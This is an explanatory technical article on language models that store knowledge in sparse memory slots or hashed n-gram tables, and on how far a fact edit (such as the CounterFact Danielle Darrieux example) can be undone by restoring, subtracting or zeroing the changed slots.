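# Shared memory slots and the limits of rolling back a language model's updates slot by slot

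## How memory slots are read, updated and reset

A language model predicts the next piece of text, called a token, from the text that comes before it. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In a conventional dense model, every input passes through all of them, so nobody can isolate the few numbers that hold one fact and remove them. Some newer models keep part of their knowledge in a large table and read only a handful of its rows for each input. Each row is a memory slot, a trainable vector that is used only when the input selects it. Developers can teach such a model something new by changing a few hundred slots and leaving everything else as it was. This suggests that they could easily undo an update by restoring the changed slots to their previous values.

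CounterFact, a collection of false facts used to test edits to language models, includes a request to change the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Suppose an operator makes this edit in a model with memory slots, learns that the new fact is false, and copies the old slot values back. To check that the false fact is gone, the operator can test whether the model again completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". The model should also give "French" for a wording the operator never used, such as "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". To check whether anything else has changed, the operator can use the prompt about Montesquieu's native language that CounterFact pairs with the edit. The answer to that prompt should be French before the edit, after it, and after the old values are restored.

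Few researchers have tested rolling back a language model's updates slot by slot. Most of the evidence comes from work on adding updates and bears only indirectly on removing them.

### Slots that a query selects

Most language models are Transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each input token, the layers pass a vector called the hidden state up the stack. Attention layers mix information between tokens, while dense feed-forward layers process each token separately. A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer and looks up its output in a table. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oguz and colleagues (2025) scaled such tables to 128 billion parameters and found that they helped most on factual tasks.

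In a memory layer, slot $i$ has a key, which serves as its address, and a value $v_i$, which holds its content. Write $x$ for the hidden state that enters the layer, $q(x)$ for the query that a learned projection makes from it, and $K$ for the matrix of all keys. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, use this lookup:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}(Kq(x),\,k), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(K_I\,q(x)), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i$$

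$$\text{output} = W_2^{\top}\big(y \odot \mathrm{silu}(W_1^{\top}x)\big)$$

The layer scores every key against the query and keeps the $k$ keys with the highest scores. The softmax turns those $k$ scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses them to take a weighted sum of the $k$ corresponding values. A gate then scales each component of the sum by an amount that depends on $x$ through the matrix $W_1$ and the smooth function $\mathrm{silu}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. Finally, $W_2$ maps the result back to the size of the hidden state.

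If $k = 2$ and the top scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. For the values $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, the weighted sum $y$ is $(0.73, 0.54)$.

An update that changes only values has a simple effect on this sum. If each slot $i$ moves from $v_i$ to $v_i + \Delta_i$, then

$$\Delta y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i \Delta_i .$$

Adding $(1, 0)$ to the second slot of the example moves $y$ by $(0.27, 0)$. Every input that selects the slot gets a share of the change, even if the input is unrelated to the new fact. If none of an input's tokens read a changed slot, the network's output for that input is exactly the same as before.

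The model in Lin and colleagues' experiments has 22 layers and, in its base version, 1.3 billion parameters. Layer 12 is the memory layer. It has one million slots, each with a value of 1,024 numbers, so the values alone come to about a billion parameters. Four heads, which are parallel lookups with their own key projections, select $k = 32$ slots each, so each token requires 128 slot reads. One head reads 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 value parameters per token, whereas the dense layer that the memory layer replaced used about 50 million parameters per token.

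Comparing each query with a million separate keys would be slow, so the layer builds each key from two halves and searches the halves separately. About a thousand half-keys on each side give a million combinations. Roughly a thousand slots share each half-key, so an update that changed one would affect when the layer selects any of those slots. Sparse memory finetuning, the update method described below, does not change the keys.

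### Slots that the last few tokens select

N-gram memory finds its slots without a query. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Engram, in which the n-grams ending at the current token determine which slots the model reads. The model first merges tokens that differ only in such things as capitalisation, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. A table with a row for every possible n-gram would still be far too large, so a hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic that turns its input into a row number, maps each n-gram to a row in a smaller table. Different n-grams can land on the same row. To reduce the effect of these collisions, Engram uses several hash functions, each with its own table, because two n-grams that share a row in one table will usually have different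 rows in another.

For the token at position $t$, n-gram length $n$ and hash head $j$, the lookup is

$$z_{t,n,j} = \varphi_{n,j}(x'_{t-n+1},\dots,x'_t), \qquad e_{t,n,j} = E_{n,j}[z_{t,n,j}],$$

where $x'$ stands for the merged tokens, $\varphi$ for the hash function and $E$ for the table. The model joins all the retrieved slots into one long vector $e_t$. How much of it gets through depends on the context:

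$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \tilde v_t = \alpha_t W_V e_t .$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, $d$ is its length, RMSNorm rescales its input to a standard size, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. When the retrieved vector fits the context badly, the gate $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero. A short convolution then mixes in neighbouring positions, and the model adds the result to the hidden state.

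In the Darrieux example, suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. At the surname in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the model reads the slots for "Danielle Darrieux" and the slots for "of Danielle Darrieux". At the surname in the paraphrase "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language", it reads the first set but not the second. An edit made only to the slots for "of Danielle Darrieux" would therefore have no effect on the paraphrase.

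Both designs divide the network into memory slots, a readout and a backbone. The readout sits between the slots and the backbone, and consists of projections and gates, shared by all slots, that turn retrieved values into a change in the hidden state. These are $W_1$ and $W_2$ in a memory layer, and $W_K$, $W_V$, the gate and the convolution in Engram. The backbone is the rest of the network, which includes the attention layers, dense feed-forward layers and token embeddings.

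An n-gram address depends only on the text, so no update to the model can change it, and an operator can list the slots a sentence maps to without running the network. A memory-layer address also depends on the keys, the query projection and every layer below the memory layer, so retraining any of these can send the same sentence to different slots.

Large models now use n-gram memory. DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion backbone parameters and another 196 billion in Engram tables. The tables form two modules, at layers 1 and 14 counting from zero. Each module uses eight hash heads for each n-gram length of two, three and four tokens. It therefore has 24 tables of about 16 million slots each, and reads one slot from each table per token. The developers dropped Engram's convolution because its gains did not justify the complexity. The Qwen Team's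 *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) presents Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters plus 51 billion in n-gram tables. A single layer near the bottom of the network reads those tables, which are stored in the host computer's memory rather than on the accelerator chips. LongCat-Flash-Lite has no context gate and averages the retrieved vectors with the token's own embedding. Several results below come from editing experiments on this model in *EngramEdit*, by Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026).

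### Writing new knowledge into a few slots

Here, an update is any deliberate change after training that teaches or revises knowledge, and an edit is an update that concerns a single fact. The best-described method for updating memory layers is sparse memory finetuning, which Lin and colleagues introduced.

1. Before any update, the developer runs 1,000 batches of ordinary web text through the model and notes which slots each batch reads.
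2. The developer runs a batch of new material and counts how often it reads each slot.
3. A score ranks the slots, favouring those that this batch reads often and ordinary text seldom. The top $t$ slots become trainable.
4. A gradient step, the usual small correction towards better predictions, changes the values of those $t$ slots. All other slots, all keys, the readout and the backbone stay fixed.
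5. The next batch gets its own top $t$.

The model still reads every slot it selects during training. Only the correction is confined to the $t$ chosen ones.

To teach single facts, Lin and colleagues turned 1,000 trivia questions into statements and filled each batch with 64 sequences of up to 64 tokens, all paraphrases of one statement. At 128 reads per token, the model can make up to 524,288 slot reads per batch, many from the same slots. Changing $t = 500$ slots was enough for the best performance. For Wikipedia passages, which contain more information per batch, they used $t = 10{,}000$.

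A backup seems to need little storage, since the old values of 500 slots amount to 512,000 numbers, or about one megabyte at two bytes each. A thousand steps that each update 500 slots change at most 500,000 slots, and fewer if some slots are chosen more than once.

The list of chosen slots is a reliable record of what changed only if the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, leaves all other slots alone. Lin and colleagues began with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and found that its momentum, weight decay and adaptive step sizes interact with sparse updates in unexpected ways. Momentum carries part of an old gradient into later steps, so a slot can keep changing after it has dropped out of the top $t$, and weight decay shrinks parameters that received no gradient. They switched to plain gradient descent because it reduced forgetting. They measured learning and forgetting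 but did not test undoing an update. For an operator who wants to undo one, comparing the whole table before and after the update is safer than relying on the list.

### Restoring, subtracting and zeroing

An operator can reset a changed slot in three ways. Restoring copies back the value the slot had before the update. Subtracting removes only the change that this one update made. Zeroing sets the slot to zero, which also removes whatever it held before the update. Where the difference does not matter, "reset" means any of the three.

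For example, a slot might hold two numbers, $v_0 = (0.4, -0.2)$. Update A adds $\Delta_A = (0.3, 0.1)$, which gives $(0.7, -0.1)$. Update B later adds $\Delta_B = (-0.1, 0.2)$, which gives $(0.6, 0.1)$. The operator then wants to undo update A.

| Operation | New value | If only A has happened | If B came after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring | $v_0$ | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Subtracting | $v - \Delta_A$ | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.3, 0.0) |
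| Zeroing | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When only A has been applied, restoring and subtracting give the same result. If B was applied after A, restoring erases both changes, while subtracting removes only A's. Zeroing gives the same result in both cases and loses the original $(0.4, -0.2)$. Its only advantage is that, unlike the other two, it needs no record of past values or changes.

Restoring and subtracting both depend on something the operator saved when applying the update. Li (2026), in *Towards Version-aware Operations and Transaction Memories for Multi-layer MeMo*, proposes building this record into the system for MeMo, a type of language model with explicit memories and operations for memorising and forgetting. The system records each change of knowledge as an ordered series of small edits, along with an inverse program that a rollback command can run later. Li only outlines how rollback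 could be evaluated, so the proposal helps describe a good record but is not evidence that rollback works.

### What counts as a clean rollback

A clean rollback is an undo after which the target knowledge is gone and all other knowledge, old and new, is as it would have been without the update. The standard of comparison is a reference model that never had the update but is otherwise identical, including any later updates. Two tests follow from this definition:

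- Removal. On questions about the target, in any wording, the rolled-back model answers as the reference model does.
- Preservation. On all other questions it also answers as the reference model does, whether the knowledge dates from the original training or from another update.

The reference model is the copy saved before the unwanted update, unless other updates have followed. In that case, the operator would have to create the reference model by going back to that copy and replaying every later update without the unwanted one. Slot-level undo was supposed to avoid this replay, which takes a lot of computation.

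The removal test also needs a reference, because checking that the model no longer favours the false answer is not enough. Cai and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in LongCat-Flash-Lite, storing the changes apart from the original table so that they could switch them off. They tested the edits on 2,000 edit prompts and 4,000 paraphrases, counting a success whenever the model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the old one, and recorded 5,850 successes. When they switched off the changes for the tested fact and left the original slots active, 5,228 of these prompts went back to favouring the old answer. This experiment did measure an undo, and it appeared to leave the false fact intact for 622 prompts, more than a tenth of the successes.

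But the unedited model had already favoured the "new" answer on 9.5% of the edit prompts and 11.2% of the paraphrases, about 640 of the 6,000 in total, so zero would have been the wrong target for the success rate. If these are largely the same prompts, very little of the edit was left.

A thorough experiment should check both that the removed edit is gone and that the other edits still work, because the first result doesn't establish the second. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) tests both in a different architecture, where each edit has its own small add-on module and a key that activates it. After the researchers deleted one edit's key, the model returned to its original answer for that question, and edits whose keys remained still produced their new answers. The experiment tests an undo directly, but in a system that stores each edit separately,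 which memory slots don't guarantee.

### When the undo is exact

Restoring slots must work in one case, when the update changed only slot values, the operator saved an exact copy of every value the update replaced, and no later update followed. Restoring all of those slots then returns every parameter to its earlier value. Because the model's output depends only on its input and parameters, this recovers the earlier model exactly.

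In this case, sharing slots among unrelated inputs does not by itself make an update harder to undo. A slot that half of all sentences use can be reset to its old value as easily as one that a single name selects, regardless of how the readout combines the slots.

"Exactly" refers to the model's stored numbers. Its outputs can still vary slightly between runs because computers round intermediate results. Cai and colleagues suggest that this explains small differences between the outputs of the model with all its changes switched off and separately recorded outputs of the unedited model. Comparing the tables bit by bit shows whether the restoration is complete. A developer who plans to continue training should also restore the optimizer's momentum, because it may still contain a trace of the withdrawn update.

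Subtracting an update is less safe than restoring a copy of the old slot, although the two would give the same result in exact arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* stores its n-gram tables in an 8-bit format. In a common 8-bit format, the available numbers are 1/32 apart between 0.25 and 0.5, and 1/16 apart between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a slot contains 0.40625 and an update adds 0.3. The sum, 0.70625, rounds to 0.6875. Subtracting 0.3 then gives 0.3875, which rounds to 0.375 instead of the original 0.40625. The operator can avoid this error by recording the actual change in the stored value, 0.28125, instead of the intended 0.3, but this may still fail if a later update introduces new rounding. Restoring a copy avoids the arithmetic, provided the copy includes any scaling factor stored with the numbers.

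In each harder case, one of the conditions fails. If an operator resets only some of the changed slots, the rest may be enough to bring "English" back. If a later update has written to the same slots, restoring them removes that update too. An operator without a saved copy may have to zero the slots, which also erases their older content. If the update also trained the readout or the backbone, part of the false fact may be stored there, and resetting slots won't remove that part.

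## Why some slots are read by many unrelated inputs

In the memory layer that Lin and colleagues updated, the model reads 128 of a million slots for each token. If it spread its reads evenly, it would read each slot for about one token in 7,800. In real models, some slots are almost never read, while others, the high-traffic slots, are read for a large share of all text, whatever its subject.

The number of inputs that read a slot matters only when an operator cannot restore the earlier model exactly. If many inputs read a slot, two updates are more likely to both write to it, so undoing the first is more likely to disturb the second. Zeroing such a slot also affects more text.

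### Measuring how evenly a model uses its slots

Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, introduced the two-part keys that memory layers still use, together with two measures of slot use. For both measures, they ran test text through the model and added up the weight that each slot received:

$$z'_i = \sum_x w(x)_i, \qquad z_i = \frac{z'_i}{\sum_j z'_j}.$$

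Here $w(x)_i$ is the weight of slot $i$ for input $x$, which is zero if the input does not select the slot. The number $z_i$ is therefore the slot's share of all reading. Memory usage is the fraction of slots whose share is above zero. The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from uniform use,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log|K| + \sum_i z_i \log z_i,$$

where $|K|$ is the number of slots. It is zero when all slots have equal shares and reaches its maximum, $\log|K|$, when one slot takes all the reading.

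Suppose a table has four slots with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first term is $\log 4 = 1.386$. In the sum, the busy slot contributes $0.7 \log 0.7 = -0.250$ and each of the others contributes $0.1 \log 0.1 = -0.230$, for a total of −0.940. The divergence is about 0.45 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Memory usage is 100%, although one slot accounts for 70% of the reading.

A KL value is easier to picture as a number of slots. An evenly used memory with the same spread of reads would have $|K|e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ slots, which is 2.6 in this example. The last column of the table below applies this conversion to Lample and colleagues' results with six-layer models.

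| Memory layer | Slots | Usage | KL | Equivalent evenly used slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At layer 1 | 262,144 | 100% | 2.23 | 28,000 |
| At layer 5 | 262,144 | 97.9% | 0.68 | 133,000 |
| Queries not normalised | 1,048,576 | 25.8% | 2.06 | 134,000 |
| Queries normalised | 1,048,576 | 80.3% | 0.95 | 406,000 |
| One full key per slot | 147,456 | 10.1% | 2.77 | 9,000 |
| Two-part keys | 147,456 | 99.6% | 0.65 | 77,000 |

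The first two rows show that usage can be misleading. At layer 1, the model read every slot while processing the test text, but its reads were far more concentrated than at layer 5. This is probably because the hidden state near the input depends mostly on the current word, so common words keep producing similar queries.

Kim and Jung (2020), in *Large Product Key Memory for Pretrained Language Models*, found a more extreme case. They added memory layers to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Each head selected 32 slots per lookup, and the model used almost all the slots in the table by the ordinary measure. But when Kim and Jung counted only slots that ever came first in a lookup, they found about 2% of the table at layer 4 and 84% at layer 8.

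At layer 4, the divergence was 1.62 when calculated from how often the model selected each slot and 1.99 when calculated from the weights it gave the slots, so the weights were more concentrated than the selections. When a slot is reset, the number of selections determines how many inputs the change can affect, and the weights determine how far it moves the output for each one.

### Causes in memory layers

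Some content is useful for almost any input. Lin and colleagues suggest, as a likely explanation rather than a measured result, that certain slots help the model predict sentence structure or features of a broad domain. For example, the prompts "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The native language of Montesquieu is" both call for the name of a language. A slot that makes language names more probable would help with both, so changing that slot to edit Darrieux's mother tongue could also alter the answer about Montesquieu.

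*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that lower layers use memory for more general purposes. Its memory layer rewrites its slots as it reads a text, and a gate controls how much of the retrieved value reaches the rest of the network. Zhao and Jones ran a Wikipedia article about the company Sakana AI through a model with two of these layers. The gate stayed high for almost every token at layer 2, but at layer 10 it rose mainly for rare names such as "Llion Jones". The evidence comes from a single article, and the gate shows how much the model relies on memory, not which slots it reads.

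High traffic can also come from the keys. Most memory layers score a key by its dot product with the query, and a long key can get a high score without being close to the query. For the query $(1, 0)$, an identical key scores 1, but the key $(2, 2)$ scores 2 and wins. It would also beat many other keys for queries pointing in roughly the same direction. Zhao and Jones replace the dot product with

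$$-\log\left(0.001 + \lVert q - k \rVert^2\right),$$

which depends only on the distance between the query $q$ and the key $k$. The identical key now scores 6.9 and the long key −1.6. Training with this score moves keys towards the centres of clusters of queries, and Zhao and Jones found that it improved their model's performance.

Training can widen an early imbalance because it changes only the slots that the model selects. A slot that goes unselected for some time no longer fits the rest of the network, which has kept changing, so the model becomes even less likely to select it. Kim and Jung call this catastrophic drift. They reduced it by starting with a network already trained without memory and by adding the memory layer alongside the feed-forward layer instead of replacing it. With both changes, the proportion of slots at layer 4 that ever came first rose from 2.2% to 98.2%, and the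 weight-based divergence fell from 1.99 to 0.58.

Lample and colleagues' results support this. Normalising the queries, which keeps them spread out over the space of keys, raised the share of slots used in a million-slot table from 25.8% to 80.3%. Two-part keys had an even larger effect in the smaller table. One plausible explanation is that many slots share each half-key, so a half-key is still trained even when most of its slots go unread.

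Zhao and Jones use the term slot collapse for a state in which the model uses only a small fraction of its slots. Their remedy is an extra training objective for the keys. For each half of the key, the model averages the selection weights over a chunk of text, normally 512 tokens, to get the distributions $\bar p^1$ and $\bar p^2$. It then adjusts the keys to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{addr}} = -H(\bar p^1) - H(\bar p^2), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

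The entropy $H$ is highest when all half-keys have equal shares. The divergence from uniform use equals the logarithm of the number of half-keys minus $H$, so this objective reduces the divergence for each set of half-keys. Individual queries can still be selective, because only the average over the chunk has to be even.

The model can use half-keys evenly without using slots evenly. Two half-keys on each side give four slots. If half the queries select the first half-key on both sides and the rest select the second on both sides, each half-key has a share of 0.5, but the model reads only two of the four slots. The remedy also complicates an undo because it changes the keys while the model is in use. An operator who wanted to return to an earlier state would have to restore the keys as well as the values.

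Many tokens share each slot even when all slots are used equally often. Zhao and Jones's table has 262,144 slots, and each token selects eight, so with perfectly even use, about one token in 33,000 would still select any given slot. A low KL value doesn't show whether those tokens concern the same subject or have nothing in common.

Finally, different parts of a network can read the same table. In Lample and colleagues' design, each head has its own keys, but all the heads share one set of values. With four heads, every slot has four addresses, and a query close to any of them can reach it. Two heads usually select different slots for the same input, so using several heads increases the number of slots the model uses, but it also gives unrelated inputs more routes to each slot.

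Layers can share a table too. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) describes a memory in which the text selects a group of slots and the hidden state determines which of them the model reads. In one experiment, the current pair of tokens selected the group, and all the memory layers read from a single table to save parameters. The model had six memory layers with six heads each, and every head selected two slots. In the smallest version, a group contained six slots, so the model read from the same six slots 72 times for each token. Changing one of those slots could affect the network at six depths. Lin and colleagues' model has a single memory layer, so it avoids this kind of sharing.

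### Causes in n-gram memory

In n-gram memory, the frequency of a phrase largely determines how often the model reads its slots. Length also matters, because every text that contains "of Danielle Darrieux" also contains "Danielle Darrieux", so the model must read the shorter phrase's slots at least as often. This holds only when one n-gram is the ending of the other, since a rare pair of words can be less common than an unrelated four-word phrase. Real tokens are often pieces of words, which adds to the sharing, since the last two pieces of a French surname may also end other French surnames.

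Cai and colleagues derived a limit on how much this matters. Suppose an operator changes the slots of several n-grams, moving the slot for n-gram $j$ by $u_j$, in a model that simply adds the retrieved vectors together. Let $p_j$ be the probability that an unrelated input reads that slot at a given position, and let $s$ be the largest number of changed n-grams that can occur at one position. If $\Delta h$ is the resulting change in the memory's output, then

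$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta h \rVert^2 \le s \sum_j p_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2 .$$

The same change therefore adds a hundred times as much to the limit if unrelated text reads the slot at one position in a thousand instead of one in a hundred thousand. Cai and colleagues used the result to design edits, but the mathematics applies equally to a faulty reset, where $u_j$ is the difference between the value the reset leaves in the slot and the value the slot should have. The limit applies to the memory's output and does not measure how many answers will change.

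Since the true probabilities are unknown, Cai and colleagues estimate traffic from an n-gram's length and its frequency in up to three million English Wikipedia documents. They can do this without running the model, which would not be possible for a memory layer.

An extreme case is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which some models have. Li and colleagues point out that such a model reads the same row for "python" whether the text is about programming or snakes. Longer n-grams help only if the words that determine the meaning are close enough to be included.

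MoME gives such a token several slots and uses the hidden state to select among them. Li and colleagues tested whether this selection follows meaning, using 670 pairs of sentences in which the same word appears either in one sense or in two different senses. At 117 of the 144 places in the network where a head selects slots, the selection weights differed more, on average, for pairs with different senses than for pairs with the same sense. When they compared only which slots the heads selected, 110 places showed the same pattern. The selection therefore partly separates a word's senses, but it makes rollback harder because an operator can no longer work out from a sentence alone which slots the model will read.

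Because of hash collisions, even a rare phrase can map to a slot that is read often. A slot is read as often as all the n-grams that map to it combined. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion different pairs. If all of them occurred, a table with 16 million slots, the size used in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, would average about 600 pairs per slot. Most pairs never appear in real text, but those that do still have to share slots.

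Using several hash functions makes it unlikely that a phrase shares all of its slots with common n-grams, but it may still share at least one. Suppose common n-grams occupy a tenth of the slots in each of eight tables. A rare name that reads one slot from each table has a one in a hundred million chance of sharing all eight, but a 57% chance ($1 - 0.9^8$) of sharing at least one. Editing every slot for that name would then probably change something that common text reads.

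Cai and colleagues avoid such collisions by storing a separate change for each exact n-gram. They also tested two simple methods and measured specificity, the share of unrelated test questions that the model still answers correctly, after 2,000 CounterFact edits. The first method trained the hashed table directly, changing the slots for every token in the edit prompt, and scored 66.6%. The second changed only the n-grams ending at the last token of the subject's name, stored those changes separately, and scored 85.2%. Collisions may explain part of the gap, but the first method also changed the slots for ordinary phrases such as "The mother tongue", so the comparison does not isolate the effect of collisions.

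### Scoring a single slot

Usage and KL describe a whole table. An operator who is deciding where to write an update, or how risky a reset would be, needs to know about individual slots. The score that Lin and colleagues use to choose slots is TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are typical of one document and uncommon in others. For slot $i$ it is

$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{r_i}{R}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1}.$$

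Here $r_i$ is the number of times the new material reads slot $i$, $R$ is its total number of reads across all slots, and $n_i$ is the number of the $N = 1{,}000$ background batches that read slot $i$ at least once.

Suppose a batch of new material makes 1,000 reads. One slot receives 40 of them and appears in 990 of the 1,000 background batches, so it scores $0.04 \times \log(1001/991)$, or about 0.0004. Another slot receives five reads and appears in nine background batches, so it scores $0.005 \times \log(1001/10)$, or about 0.023. The second slot scores far higher, although it receives an eighth as many reads. A slot that appears in every background batch scores zero however often the new material reads it. These figures use natural logarithms, but another base would scale all the scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

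Lin and colleagues use the ranking to reduce forgetting when they add knowledge. The background counts would also help in planning a reset, since they identify slots that ordinary text depends on. In Lin and colleagues' model, the counts stay valid after an update because sparse memory finetuning doesn't change how the model chooses which slots to read for a given text. This would not hold in a model with several memory layers, where changing a lower layer can alter the queries in the layers above it.

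The score counts the background batches in which a slot is read, not the number of reads in each batch, so it depends on batch size. If reads occur independently, a slot that is read for one token in 10,000 will appear in about a third of batches of 4,096 tokens, but in 96% of batches of 32,768 tokens. With large batches, moderately busy slots can therefore appear to be needed for all text.

The scores also depend on the choice of background text. Almost any sample will use the slots that help with sentence structure. But ordinary web text might rarely use a slot for general cardiology, so that slot could receive a high score when the model learns a fact about one heart drug. Changing it could still affect what the model has learned about every other heart drug. An operator could reduce this risk by adding medical text to the background sample.

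### Why edits need shared slots

After making 2,000 CounterFact edits to their model, Cai and colleagues tested it on prompts about other subjects. Before the edits, the model preferred the correct answer on 17,534 of these prompts. Afterwards, it no longer did on 567 of them (3.2%). Of those 567 prompts, 92% contained at least one n-gram that an edit had changed.

The failure rate differed greatly between two groups of unrelated prompts. Of those that contained no changed n-gram, only 44 failed, a rate of 0.28%, which implies that there were roughly 15,700 of them. That leaves about 1,800 prompts that did read a changed slot, and between a quarter and a third of these failed. The experiment measured damage from adding edits and did not test whether removing them would repair it.

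Cai and colleagues' experiment with n-gram lengths shows why writing only to slots that nothing else reads fails. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits several times, each time allowing changes only to n-grams of certain lengths. They measured success on the edit prompts, generalization (success on paraphrases that the editing method had not seen) and specificity.

| N-gram lengths changed | Edit prompts | Generalization | Specificity |
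|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 96.4% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 83.2% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 68.9% | 57.8% | 87.4% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 74.6% |

Edits to runs of four tokens had no detectable effect on unrelated questions, but they failed on more than two fifths of the paraphrases. As in the Darrieux example, a paraphrase often puts different words before the name, so the edit has no effect. These edits did poorly even on the original prompts, perhaps partly because some prompts begin with a short name, which leaves too few tokens for a run of four.

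The pair "Danielle Darrieux" appears in almost any wording of the question. Changing only two-token runs raised generalization to 96.4% and left specificity about two points below the unedited model's. This seems worthwhile, but more sharing isn't always better. When Cai and colleagues added single tokens to lengths two to four, specificity fell from 85.2% to 74.6% and generalization did not improve. The two-token runs already reached nearly all the paraphrases, so the extra sharing mostly exposed other text to the edits.

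The slots that let the model recall a fact under new wordings are therefore also the ones it is most likely to read for other inputs. This limits how much safer an operator can make a reset. Resetting only the slots for longer runs of tokens, and not the two-token slots, would protect other text, but the model would probably still answer "English" to many paraphrases.

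## How many slots hold one fact, and what a partial reset leaves behind

Restoring every changed slot from an exact copy removes the whole update, but an operator may have reason to reset only some of them. A later update may have written to some of the same slots, or the operator may have no saved copy and have to zero them. In both cases, the operator may want to leave the most heavily used slots alone. The operator may also lack a list of what changed. Running the false statement through the model shows which slots the model reads for that wording, but the update may have changed only some of those, and it may also have changed slots that the model reads only for other wordings. A list kept during training can also be incomplete, because some optimizers change slots that are not on it.

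### Core sets

To estimate how many slots a fact occupies, Lin and colleagues identified the slots that the model read both for every training paraphrase of the fact and for the question that tests it. This core set usually contained 100 to 500 slots, while the model read roughly 1,000 to 100,000 slots for a whole batch. They also looked for the smallest number of trainable slots per batch that still let the model learn the answer.

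| Fact | Slots in the core set | Trainable slots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban | 477 | 25 |
| Name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| First US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

The golf fact has fewer than half as many core slots as the swimming fact but needed four times as many trainable slots, so the size of a core set is a poor guide to how many slots must change. Lin and colleagues did not test fewer than 25 trainable slots in their main comparison of settings, so fewer might have been enough for the other two facts.

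The training method chooses slots without using the test question, so it may change slots outside the core set. When Lin and colleagues trained 100 slots per batch, the model tended to read the chosen slots and the core slots at the same points in a sentence, often where a name begins or ends. They judged this from examples and did not report how many slots the two groups shared. If an operator reset only the core set, changed slots outside it could still lead the model to state the false fact for some wordings of the question.

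These experiments measured only learning, so they do not show how many slots an operator would have to reset to remove a fact from the model.

The learning result does imply, though, that a large partial reset can fail when the update is the simplest kind, a single step of plain gradient descent. The model reads all its selected slots during that step, whether or not they are trainable, so the correction to one slot does not depend on how many others are trainable. Training 500 slots and then restoring all but the 25 highest-ranked therefore produces exactly the same model as training those 25 alone. If training those 25 was enough to teach the fact, resetting the other 475 does not remove it. After several steps the match is only approximate, because each correction depends on the earlier ones.

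### Why removing a fact can take more slots than teaching it

To see how much of an edit is left, an operator can measure how strongly the model prefers the new answer to the old one. Cai and colleagues score an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by its average log-probability per token, and take the difference between the two answers' scores:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \text{margin}(x) = \text{score}(x, y_{\text{new}}) - \text{score}(x, y_{\text{old}}).$$

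A positive margin means that the model favours the new answer.

Suppose the margin for "English" over "French" is −2 in the unedited model, and an edit changes ten slots that each add 0.5, raising the margin to +3. Changing five slots would have been enough to teach the false fact, since that gives a margin of +0.5. But to make the model prefer "French" again, the operator has to restore seven of the ten. If the edit had changed twenty slots, five would still have been enough to teach the fact, but the operator would have to restore seventeen.

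After either of these resets, the margin is −0.5 instead of the original −2. The model answers "French", but a slightly different prompt could make it answer "English" again. Contributions in a real network do not add up this neatly, so the example shows only why the two numbers can differ.

### Switching off the changes for one fact

Cai and colleagues' test of undoing edits gives direct evidence about a complete reset of one fact. Their 2,000 CounterFact edits changed the vectors for 9,253 n-grams. For each fact, they used the original prompt and up to four model-written paraphrases, and changed the n-grams ending at the last token of the subject's name. They then ran the same edited model under four conditions and counted how many of the 5,850 prompts on which the edits had succeeded no longer led the model to favour the new answer.

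| Changes switched off | Number switched off | Prompts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Those for the tested fact | 4.679 on average | 5,228 |
| Random others | Same number and n-gram lengths | 0 |
| All | 9,253 | Nearly the same share as for the tested fact |

Switching off fewer than five changes per fact had almost the same effect on these prompts as switching off all 9,253. Switching off randomly chosen changes moved the average margin by only −0.0003, unsurprisingly, since a prompt about Danielle Darrieux rarely reads a change made for another name. Cai and colleagues matched the random changes by number and n-gram length, but not by size or phrase frequency, and they drew only one random set.

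The model still favoured the new answer on 622 prompts, about as many as before editing. Switching off all the changes returns the model to its original table, so any prompt that still favours the new answer would also have done so before editing, apart from rounding differences. Switching off only the tested fact's changes gave nearly the same failure rate, so the unedited model probably favoured the new answer on most of the 622 prompts too.

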